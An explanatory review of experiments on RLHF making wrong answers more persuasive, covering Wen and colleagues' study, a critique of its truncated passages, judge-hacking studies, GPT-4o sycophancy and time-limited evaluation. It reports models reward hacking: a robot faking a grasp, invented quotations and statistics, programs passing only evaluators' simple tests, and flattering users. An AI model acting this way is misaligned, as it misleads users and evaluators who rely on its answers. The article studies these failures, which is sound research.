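# How far experiments on persuasive but incorrect AI answers generalise

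## What does it mean for a wrong answer to be persuasive, and for that finding to hold elsewhere?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, by rewarding it for outputs that people rate highly. People sometimes approve of wrong answers, so this training may make a model's wrong answers harder to catch. Several experiments found that after training, evaluators accepted more of the model's wrong answers, while the share of its answers that were right hardly changed. Each experiment used particular evaluators, tasks, time limits and models, but the results are interesting mostly for what they imply about others.

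### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning improves a program by letting it act and rewarding what goes well. The reward is easy to define in a game, because the rules already define winning, but nobody has a comparable rule for a good answer to an open question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the way round this difficulty, because people who cannot write down a formula for what they want can still choose between two outputs. Researchers developed the method between 2017 and 2022, first for learning rewards from preferences in general, then for summarising text and following instructions.

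1. The model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt.
2. Human annotators say which output they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences.
4. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

In the fourth step, the reward model rates outputs in place of the annotators, who could not rate every output produced during optimisation. Some developers now use direct preference optimisation instead. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that this method drops the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. That removes one source of error, but when the pairs come from people, training still fits the model to their preferences.

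OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early failure with a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts through a camera. The robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI dealt with this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

The robot need not have intended to deceive anyone. People rewarded what looked like a grasp, and a hand placed in their line of sight to the object looked like one. The same could happen with text. Suppose annotators prefer answers with supporting quotations but seldom check the quotations. The reward model then scores answers with quotations higher, whether the quotations are real or invented, and optimisation produces more of both.

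This is called reward hacking, where the model scores well on its reward without doing well on what people wanted. It can happen even when the reward model predicts human preferences accurately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, attributes this to a shift in the data. Developers check the reward model on one set of outputs, but optimisation then moves the language model towards other outputs, including some that the reward model scores too highly. Errors that were rare in the outputs developers checked can become common in the ones the language model now produces.

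### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the main experiment on the subject, distinguishes three quantities. True correctness is what the developers want. The human verdict is what a person concludes about the output, usually in limited time. The training proxy is the automatic score that training optimises, such as the output of a reward model. Experimenters cannot observe true correctness directly, so they use a gold label, a verdict that they treat as the truth but that can be mistaken.

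A model can exploit the proxy without fooling anybody. Wen and colleagues cite a program that was meant to play a boat game but went round in circles hitting the same target, and a summariser that scored highly on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries. A person who looks at either can see that something is wrong and reject it. Exploiting the proxy produces persuasive wrong answers only if the people who judge the outputs later share the proxy's flaw. This is plausible when the proxy was learned from people, since it will have picked up their habits, such as approving answers that are long, assertive or flattering. But the model is optimised against the proxy, not the later evaluators, so what works on the proxy may not work on them.

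The pattern to look for after RLHF is a rise in the proxy score and human approval without a comparable rise in correctness. If correctness rises as much as approval, the training has worked as intended. If only the proxy score rises, the model has exploited its reward model without persuading people.

### Counting persuasion

Take 100 outputs, half of them right by the gold labels, and one evaluator who approves or rejects each. The numbers are invented.

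| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Correctness is the share of outputs that the gold labels mark as right, here 50%. Approval is the share that the evaluator judges to be right, here 60%. The approval-correctness gap is approval minus correctness, here 10 percentage points. The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs on which the evaluator and the gold label disagree. Here the evaluator rejects 10 right outputs and approves 20 wrong ones out of 100, so the rate is 30%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves, here 20 out of 50, or 40%.

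These measures can differ because the gap equals the wrong outputs approved minus the right outputs rejected (20 − 10), whereas the error rate adds the two (20 + 10). An evaluator who wrongly approved 20 outputs and wrongly rejected another 20 would have a gap of zero but an error rate of 40%.

The gap also depends on how often the model is right. If only 20 of the 100 outputs are right, the same evaluator, who approves 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, approves 48% overall, and the gap is 28 points. If 80 are right, approval is 72% and the gap is minus 8 points. Wrong answers are equally convincing in every case, so the false positive rate is a more direct measure of how convincing they are.

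The rate at which people accept wrong answers as correct can rise after training even if no individual answer has become more persuasive. This can happen if training changes which questions the model gets wrong and the remaining mistakes fall on harder questions. Wen and colleagues therefore compute the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. That makes the comparison fair but leaves out every question that only one version got wrong.

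### More lenient, or less discerning?

Even a clean rise in the false positive rate can mean two different things. The evaluator in the table approves 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. After a change in the model, the evaluator might approve 60% of wrong outputs. If approval of right outputs has also risen, to 90%, the evaluator is approving more of everything and separates right from wrong about as well as before. If approval of right outputs is still 80%, the evaluator has become worse at telling them apart.

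Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, puts numbers on the difference. It assumes that every output strikes the evaluator as more or less good, that right outputs strike the evaluator as better on average, and that the two groups overlap. The evaluator approves whatever lies above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. Leniency depends on where the threshold lies. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, give the formulas, with H for the share of right items approved, F for the share of wrong items approved, and z for the function that turns a share into a position on a bell curve:

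d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means a lean towards approval. Applied to the invented evaluator, with half of the outputs right throughout, the formulas give this:

| | Right approved | Wrong approved | Gap | Error rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 10 points | 30% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| More lenient | 90% | 60% | 25 points | 35% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
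| Less discerning | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 40% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

The gap is larger for the lenient evaluator, but the error rate is higher for the less discerning one, so which change looks worse depends on the measure used.

The c column measures the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between right and wrong outputs, so c can change even if the evaluator's threshold does not. This may have happened in the last row: if wrong outputs come to look better while right ones look the same, the midpoint rises past a fixed threshold. The middle row is also ambiguous. The evaluator may have lowered the threshold, or the model may have learned a polish that makes all of its outputs, right and wrong, look better by about the same amount. The two percentages cannot distinguish these explanations, but the second is more natural if evaluators do not know which version of the model wrote an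 output.

The distinction affects the remedy. The lenient evaluator can be told to be stricter, since a higher threshold brings the figures back to about 80% and 43%, close to where they started. The less discerning evaluator needs a better way of checking, because strictness helps much less. That evaluator could get the false positive rate back down to 40% only by also rejecting about 37% of the right outputs.

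Misinformation research has had the same confusion, in the opposite direction. *Bad News* is a browser game designed to teach players to recognise fake news, and early studies found that players trusted fake headlines less after playing it. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that when researchers re-analysed the available data using signal detection theory, in all but two cases the game had made people more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false. One exception was a large study in India that used different headlines before and after the game without swapping the sets between participants. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a version with 150 Indian participants, swapped the sets, and found no significant change in their ability to tell true from false. Some of the earlier studies looked only at false headlines,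 so they could not have revealed the problem. An RLHF experiment that reports only what happened to wrong answers has the same limitation.

### Holding elsewhere

Internal validity is whether the training caused the change in the evaluators' verdicts, rather than something else, such as a different mix of people judging the two versions of the model. Random assignment and similar precautions help rule out such alternatives. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define external validity as whether the causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. Establishing internal validity does not establish external validity. For example, an experiment can show beyond reasonable doubt that RLHF misled a certain group of students without showing whether it would mislead their professors.

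Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, distinguish generalisability from transportability. Generalisability is whether a finding extends from a sample to the larger population it came from, say from forty programming students to programming students in general. Transportability is whether it extends to a different population, such as professional security auditors, which they consider harder in general. Much of the concern about persuasive wrong answers is about transportability, because it involves evaluators, tasks and models that nobody sampled from.

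The division into four parts goes back to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who described experiments by their units, treatments, observations and settings. It fits the experiments on RLHF fairly well:

- The units, or persons, are the evaluators, with whatever skill and motivation they bring.
- The treatment is the training, which includes the reward used and the model that receives it.
- The observations, or outcomes, are the evaluators' verdicts as scored against the gold labels.
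- The settings are the tasks and the time limits.

The boundaries are not sharp. A time limit could also count as part of how the experimenter measures the verdict. It also raises the question of whether a feature of the experiment represents the idea it stands for, which Shadish and colleagues treat separately as construct validity. A reader with three minutes may or may not be a fair stand-in for a reader who could not do the task in any amount of time.

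Effects often depend on conditions that nobody has listed. Shadish and colleagues describe Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in one Boston laboratory in the 1990s. Other researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with samples shipped from Boston, until they travelled there and learned how to store and handle the drug and where to inject it. The original finding was real, but it depended on conditions that even its discoverers did not fully understand.

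The direction of a finding may still hold elsewhere even if its size does not, and the bell curve shows why. In the invented example, the less discerning evaluator's false positive rate rose from 40% to 60% because wrong outputs came to look better by about half a unit of spread. Suppose the same outputs also look half a unit better to a much stricter evaluator, who used to approve only 5% of wrong ones. That evaluator's rate rises to about 13%, an increase of 8 points instead of 20, although the change in the model is identical. In relative terms, the strict evaluator's increase is larger, since the rate more than doubles. Predicting the direction requires knowing only that the same mechanism is at work, but predicting the size also requires knowing the new evaluators' initial false positive rate and how strongly the mechanism affects them.

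Shadish and colleagues argue that the conditions that matter most are usually those that reverse an effect, since a treatment that helps some people and harms others calls for a different decision from one that helps everyone to varying degrees. Here, the effect would reverse if evaluators caught *more* wrong answers after RLHF, perhaps because they had learned to distrust a certain kind of fluency. The effect could also vanish if evaluators ignored the model's explanation and ran a complete set of tests on its program, because a persuasive style would not change the test results. The size of the effect matters too, especially to anyone deciding how much checking to pay for, since a rise of 8 points may justify much less checking than a rise of 20.

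## What did the main experiment find, and did its training resemble ordinary training?

Wen and colleagues trained two language models on rewards that imitated human judgement, then paid people to say whether the models' outputs were right. The evaluators approved more outputs after the training, although the models were right about as often as before. Another team later examined the code and found that the training had left out most of the text that the reading questions were about. How much we can infer about other systems depends largely on how we interpret that omission.

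### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems that the model had to solve in Python. Each problem comes with unit tests, 34 on average, which run the program on a given input and compare the result with the expected one. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests.

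Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small. Llama-2-7B answered the reading questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote the programs. Each first learned to imitate examples, 531 answers with arguments in one case and 2,148 correct programs in the other. Wen and colleagues then applied a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, with three different rewards:

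- **QuALITY, task-specific.** They trained a reward model on 8,525 human evaluations of arguments about QuALITY questions. The people who made those evaluations had no time limit.
- **QuALITY, general.** They trained a reward model on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type in a prompt and choose the better of two models' responses.
- **APPS.** They did not have enough human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem.

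The programming reward came out of a pilot study. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, nearly all of them simple, and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers. The two-test reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the humans' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). It therefore imitated these evaluators well, but it also fitted the training to the later evaluators' known habit of running only a few simple tests. Someone who routinely tests programs on large random inputs might have caught more of the errors, so basing the reward on the pilot probably makes the effect larger than it would be with evaluators whom nobody had studied beforehand.

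### Who judged, and for what pay

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, gave each ten practice items, and kept 35. For the programs, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. They dropped people who were very inaccurate, agreed with the model blindly, wrote careless tests, or handed in text that looked like ChatGPT's. This removed some of the people who were easiest to fool, which should make the measured effect smaller.

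Evaluators had three minutes to judge an argument, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "I'm not sure" counted as a rejection.

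Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on an argument and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For programs, their pay also depended on how confident they said they were. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while an incorrect one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Answering "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who leaned even slightly towards one verdict would therefore earn the most on average by claiming full confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. But rejecting a wrong program paid as much as approving a right one, so evaluators had no financial reason to favour approval.

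The researchers sampled 250 questions for each dataset. The models before and after RLHF were both right on about half of 200 of these questions and both wrong on the other half. On the remaining 50, only one of the two was right. The researchers then reweighted the verdicts to reflect the full set of questions. The false positive rate is based on the roughly 100 questions per set-up that both versions got wrong.

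### What the evaluators concluded

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, so the gap between approval and correctness widened by about as much as approval rose. The reading evaluators were already poor at the task before RLHF, when they were wrong more than 40% of the time. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

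The figures also indicate whether the evaluators became more lenient or less discerning. Together, the gap and the error rate determine both kinds of mistake. If correctness had not moved at all, the changes in the table would imply the following, in points of all outputs:

| Training reward | Wrong outputs approved | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +10.8 | +4.8 |
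| QuALITY, general | +8.4 | −1.0 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.4 | +0.1 |

If correctness did change, these numbers would shift by half a point for each point of change. Evaluators who had simply become more lenient would have rejected noticeably fewer correct outputs, which didn't happen in any of the three set-ups. They seem mostly to have become worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

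Wen and colleagues also compared each evaluator's error rate before and after RLHF, to check whether a few easily misled people had produced the averages. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general one and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The programming result is the least certain by this test because it comes from only ten people.

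The researchers also checked whether people had tried less hard after RLHF. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, but this is weak evidence against a drop in effort because three minutes was the limit. The programming evaluators' verdicts got worse even though they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

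### How the wrong outputs changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it sometimes invented nonsensical or irrelevant evidence, and sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it stuck to one option and supported it with more plausible inventions, such as figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing. One evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

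Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After RLHF, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though the model had never encountered those tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, yet the evaluator judged the earlier program wrong and approved the later one. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing tests of that kind.

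These examples suggest that the evaluators shared the reward's flaws, as Wen and colleagues had proposed. A control experiment gives better evidence that the flawed reward was responsible. They trained both models directly on the gold labels, so that only right answers earned a reward, and had evaluators judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imitation rewards. So whether reinforcement learning makes outputs more convincing depends on the reward.

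On the reading questions, part of this contrast arose because the control model was rewarded only for choosing the right option, not for arguing well. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered "unsure", which counted as rejection. The programming control is easier to interpret because its evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

Wen and colleagues list three limitations. They studied only two domains, their evaluators did not vary much in ability, and they asked only whether an output was right or wrong. They still expect the finding to hold in other domains, because human raters have weaknesses there too.

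### The missing passages

Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "U-Sophistry" (the U is for "unintended"), in contrast to experiments in which researchers prompt or train a model to mislead people. To support this distinction, they tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier team had used this kind of detector to recognise a deliberately sabotaged model's flawed programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. Much of the paper's importance depends on the claim that the behaviour came from what they call "a standard RLHF pipeline".

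Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this claim. Intending to build on the experiment, they first reran its code with the general reward model. Their training curve was similar, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But each trained model favoured one letter, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases, which they had not known. If A and B are correct equally often, a model that always answers B is right half the time regardless of the story, and training can improve only its argument.

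The likely cause was the code that prepared the stories, which kept only the first 482 tokens of each, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both the full and the shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o chose the correct answer from the full passage in 95% and 92% of cases respectively, so these estimates are probably fairly accurate.

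This left very little room for correctness to rise. If the model had answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed on the rest, it would have been right about 57% of the time, and it started at about 52%. To exceed 57%, it would have needed clues in the wording of the options. Half of the paper's main result, that RLHF "barely increases" correctness, was therefore close to guaranteed for the reading questions.

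The reward models did not receive the story. They scored each argument given only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. A careful reader could hardly have discovered this from the original paper, because its appendix leaves the story out of the listed input for every reading stage, including the reward model's.

The programming set-up has a milder version of the problem. The code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30 to 35% of them. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that are harder to read. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

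### The repaired run

To test whether the omissions mattered, Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but made three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama-2-7B, which could not process that much text, with Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the prompts to make the model reason before answering and to instruct the reward model to distrust any quotation that did not match the story word for word.

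This time accuracy rose together with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas the original run had ended at about 50%. The paper's appendix describes a training curve that goes from 36% to 70%, but the gain is more than 20 points either way.

The researchers had changed three things at once, so they also ran an ablation, which undoes one change and keeps the others. They took the full stories away again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories accounts for most of the improvement in the repaired run. However, accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose, and they conclude that reward hacking had disappeared even without the stories.

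That conclusion depends on a narrow definition. Chandna and colleagues count something as reward hacking only if the reward goes up *and* accuracy goes down. Wen and colleagues were worried about approval rising while correctness stayed flat, and a run whose accuracy stays near chance could fit that pattern. The ablation is also hard to reconcile with Chandna and colleagues' own summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. By their definition, the reward hacking disappeared while the text was still missing, so the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. They lacked the resources for the further run that would have separated these two explanations, as each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

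They left three other things untested:

- They did not repeat the human evaluations.
- They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although they expect the same problem there because it never received the story either.
- They did not retrain on APPS.

The repaired run's most important gap is its lack of human evaluations. Accuracy rose to 72%, which contradicts the claim that training leaves correctness unchanged and so removes the support for half of the original finding in one set-up. But without human evaluations, the false positive rate is still an open question, because we can't tell whether the remaining 28% of answers became more convincing. A model can become more accurate and also more persuasive when it is wrong, and a user who receives a wrong answer is still misled.

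### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues also published a reply from the original authors, who stand by their claim. They call their work a "model organism", meaning a failure that researchers deliberately produce in the laboratory to study. They say that flaws in the reward were part of the design, but they never prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such. They add that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that many companies cannot afford training on long texts even if the leading laboratories can. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article, and they point out that earlier experiments on QuALITY also used judges who could not read the story.

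The comparison with hurried readers is partly justified. People who rate a long answer often do not open the source, and a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to favour arguments that people accept without checking. But as Chandna and colleagues point out, the judges in those earlier experiments had some help, such as a second debater arguing the other side or a tool that showed whether a quotation really appeared in the story.

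The comparison does not cover the other omission, because shortening the story for the model that answers the questions only prevents that model from knowing the answer and does not imitate any limitation of human evaluators. The description as a model organism is also hard to reconcile with a paper that presented its training as standard and innocuous. The reply is more convincing if read as the narrower claim that RLHF can teach a model to mislead people when the reward is based on poor information, even if nobody intends that.

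### When the truth cannot be learned or cannot be checked

In the reading experiments, the model could not determine the correct answer, and the reward could not be based on whether its answer was correct. Under these two conditions, training could produce almost nothing except more persuasive arguments. How far the result extends depends partly on whether one of the conditions is enough to produce it.

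In recent experiments with language models, the reward comes from a reference-free judge, a second model (or a copy of the first) that judges whether an answer is correct without having an answer key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its own answers, and train on the ones it accepted. Over two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, measured with an answer key not used in training, stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward in a control experiment, acceptance stayed flat and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

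The wrong answers also fooled judges that had not been used in the training. A judge from the Llama family accepted 48% of wrong answers before the training and 57% afterwards. A judge from the Gemma family accepted 76% before and 92% afterwards. Even when judges from three families had to agree, 55% of wrong answers were accepted.

Zhou also derives a limit on the gap from the same bookkeeping as above:

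gap = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The false positive rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. In the main experiment, the limit was 79 points and the gap reached 73.5. On a related set of problems where the model could reason step by step, its accuracy started at 84%, and the gap was 8.6 points out of a possible 16.4. Higher accuracy limits the overall damage, but it does not make individual wrong answers less convincing. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers to these related problems after training.

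Zhou kept accuracy artificially low in the main experiment by suppressing the model's reasoning, much as the shortened stories kept it low for Wen and colleagues' model. The judge could have found the right answers, since the same model solved 93% of the problems when it worked through them itself. But seeing a plausible answer kept it from doing so. Zhou first told the judge to recompute the answer before ruling on the one it was given, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before making any comparison.

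*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to separating the two conditions. Wang trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the same kind of problem against eight judges, then repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), which shows that the model could improve on these problems. No judge produced an average gain of more than 3.7 points at any stage, and under the weaker judges accuracy eventually fell. Under a judge with three billion parameters, for example, acceptance of the larger model's answers rose from 69% to 90% while their accuracy fell from 61% to 59%.

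Even rewarding the smaller model according to the answer key did not detectably improve its accuracy. An experimenter who had tested only that model would have found rising acceptance and flat accuracy, and might have blamed the judge for both. The same mistake is possible with Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. They reported that correctness rose when they rewarded it directly, but if that control used the same shortened stories, correctness cannot have risen far unless the answer options contained clues.

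So a reward that fails to check the truth can be enough, at least for small models and automated judges. But a judge can give a useful reward without an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used about a hundred labelled examples to adjust such a judge so that its stated probabilities matched how often it was right. Training on this reward raised a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 4.65 points, and the difference between reward and truth stayed stable. On the 1,758 training problems that the model mostly failed at first, the reward still helped, but less than the answer key did. The judge also became overconfident on these problems, with an average estimate of 28% when true accuracy was 17%. Even a well-calibrated judge therefore seems less reliable on hard problems.

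Similarly, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that did not reason showed severe reward hacking, while policies trained against reasoning judges also received rising scores from a separate, larger judge. This is weaker evidence because the larger judge is also a language model, and the same tricks might work on it.

Leading developers rarely cut a story to a tenth of its length, as the original authors more or less concede. Llama 3.1, released shortly before their paper, can read 128,000 tokens. But a model may also not know the right answer because the question is too hard for it, and developers do train models on problems that the models mostly get wrong. Many training runs probably include some questions that the model can't answer correctly, whereas nearly all the questions in this experiment were like that.

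Rewards that do not check the truth are more common, though how common depends on the task. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematics and programming as the areas where software can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. For creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated work by AI agents, developers rely on learned reward models or model judges, whose scores are still proxies. As tasks approach expert difficulty, human raters may also need help finding errors.

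Wen and colleagues' programming result should therefore carry more weight than their two reading results. The reading set-ups had larger increases in the false positive rate and more evaluators, but neither the model nor the reward had access to the truth during training. In the programming set-up, most problem descriptions were complete, correctness improved when it was rewarded, and the ordinary reward checked too little. That is closer to the way a lot of real training goes wrong, although the figures come from only ten evaluators whose testing habits had shaped the reward. If the reading result depends on missing information, the effect should be much weaker on questions that could be answered from the first 482 tokens. Only about 34 of the 250 sampled questions should be of that kind, too few for a precise answer, but the comparison would take little work because the human verdicts already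 exist.

### Ratings from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems, but through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in spring 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their views too readily. The training had drawn partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

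An annotator usually judges answers to somebody else's questions, follows written instructions, and works for a company that can check the results. A user rates an answer to their own question, about their own plans or opinions, only when they feel like it, and nobody asks them to verify it. Users are therefore likely to rate agreement and praise more highly than annotators do. But users sometimes find out later that an answer was wrong, for instance when the code does not run, and annotators rarely do.

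The two are less distinct than the criticism suggests. The general reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where anonymous visitors judge responses to their own prompts, often in about a minute. This is user feedback in most respects, although the visitors compare two responses side by side and have less at stake than someone asking for advice. The GPT-4o case shows that a reward based partly on user feedback can push a widely used model towards pleasing people. However, nobody had gold labels for those conversations, so the case provides no false positive rate, and flattery can win approval without making a false statement more believable.

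## Does a short time limit stand in for a hard task?

Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten minutes to judge a program. Much of the concern about persuasive wrong answers involves tasks that people couldn't check even with plenty of time. But experimenters can score evaluators only on tasks with known answers, and we usually know an answer because somebody worked it out. So researchers often pick a task that people can do and then allow too little time for it. The results carry over to hard tasks only if hurried people make much the same mistakes as people facing a task beyond their ability.

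### Taking away time instead of knowledge

Researchers can also ask non-experts to evaluate answers that only experts can check. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. If the results are poor, the researchers revise the method and try again. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training would try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature, and clinicians would then judge how well they had done.

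Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. (Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors.) They used multiple-choice questions with existing answer keys, so they needed no experts. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that are hard for most people because they don't know the specialised subjects. The other came from QuALITY, whose stories most educated adults can understand. Bowman and colleagues made these questions hard by allowing five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

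Without the model's help, participants averaged 48.6% on QuALITY, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The published figure for people with no time limit is 93.5%, but that is the majority vote of three people, so it is fairer to compare it with the 50.0% that Bowman's participants reached when the researchers combined their votes. Either way, the difference is more than 40 points.

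These averages leave out one of the five people on each task. On QuALITY, that person scored 89% without the model and seemed to be an exceptional speed-reader, although Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating. If that person did not cheat, reading faster closed about nine-tenths of the gap, so most of the difficulty was reading time. On MMLU, which had no time limit, the excluded person scored 84% against an average of 57% and seemed to be unusually good at trivia. More time would probably not have helped the other MMLU participants much.

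### Questions that careful readers can settle

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) had already used a time limit to build the data set. Five annotators read each question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. Other annotators read the whole text and answered with no time limit. A question counts as hard if most of the timed annotators got it wrong, which was true of 49.9% of the final 6,737 questions.

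Pang and colleagues kept a question only if most of the untimed annotators agreed on the answer and found the question clear. This removed 883 of 7,620 questions. The filter is a sensible way to get reliable gold labels, but it means that careful readers can settle almost every question in QuALITY. Extra time is bound to help on such questions, whereas the tasks of most concern are those where it might not help.

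Some evidence supports using a short time limit as a stand-in for a hard task. When new annotators answered 367 of the questions without a limit, their majority vote was right on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. About 18 of the roughly 24 mistakes were on hard questions, so the mistakes people make with ample time tend to fall on questions that hurried people also get wrong. But the majority vote was still right on most of the hard questions when there was no time limit.

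The unhurried annotators took 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer all 20 questions about it, along with some follow-up questions. That is about three minutes per question, the same as Wen and colleagues allowed. Reading the text presumably takes most of that time, and each question is then fairly quick to answer. An experimenter could therefore let evaluators read one story properly and then judge many outputs about it, in a similar amount of time per output.

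### When a little more time makes no difference

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, explicitly use a short time limit as a stand-in for a hard task. They wanted to study questions that people cannot readily check, such as those about technical texts that require expertise or long texts in which the answer takes a long time to find. They chose long texts. Hired writers argued for one right and one wrong answer to each QuALITY question and chose quotations to support them. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with the passage to decide which answer was right. The quotations improved their accuracy, but the arguments did not. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

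Parrish and colleagues admit that the time limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked. In pilot studies, they varied it between 60 and 120 seconds and found virtually no difference in accuracy, which was if anything slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. This is weak evidence that time limits matter little, because an extra minute is a small addition when the story takes at least 15 minutes to read. Accuracy could stay flat for several minutes and then rise once people have time to read the relevant part.

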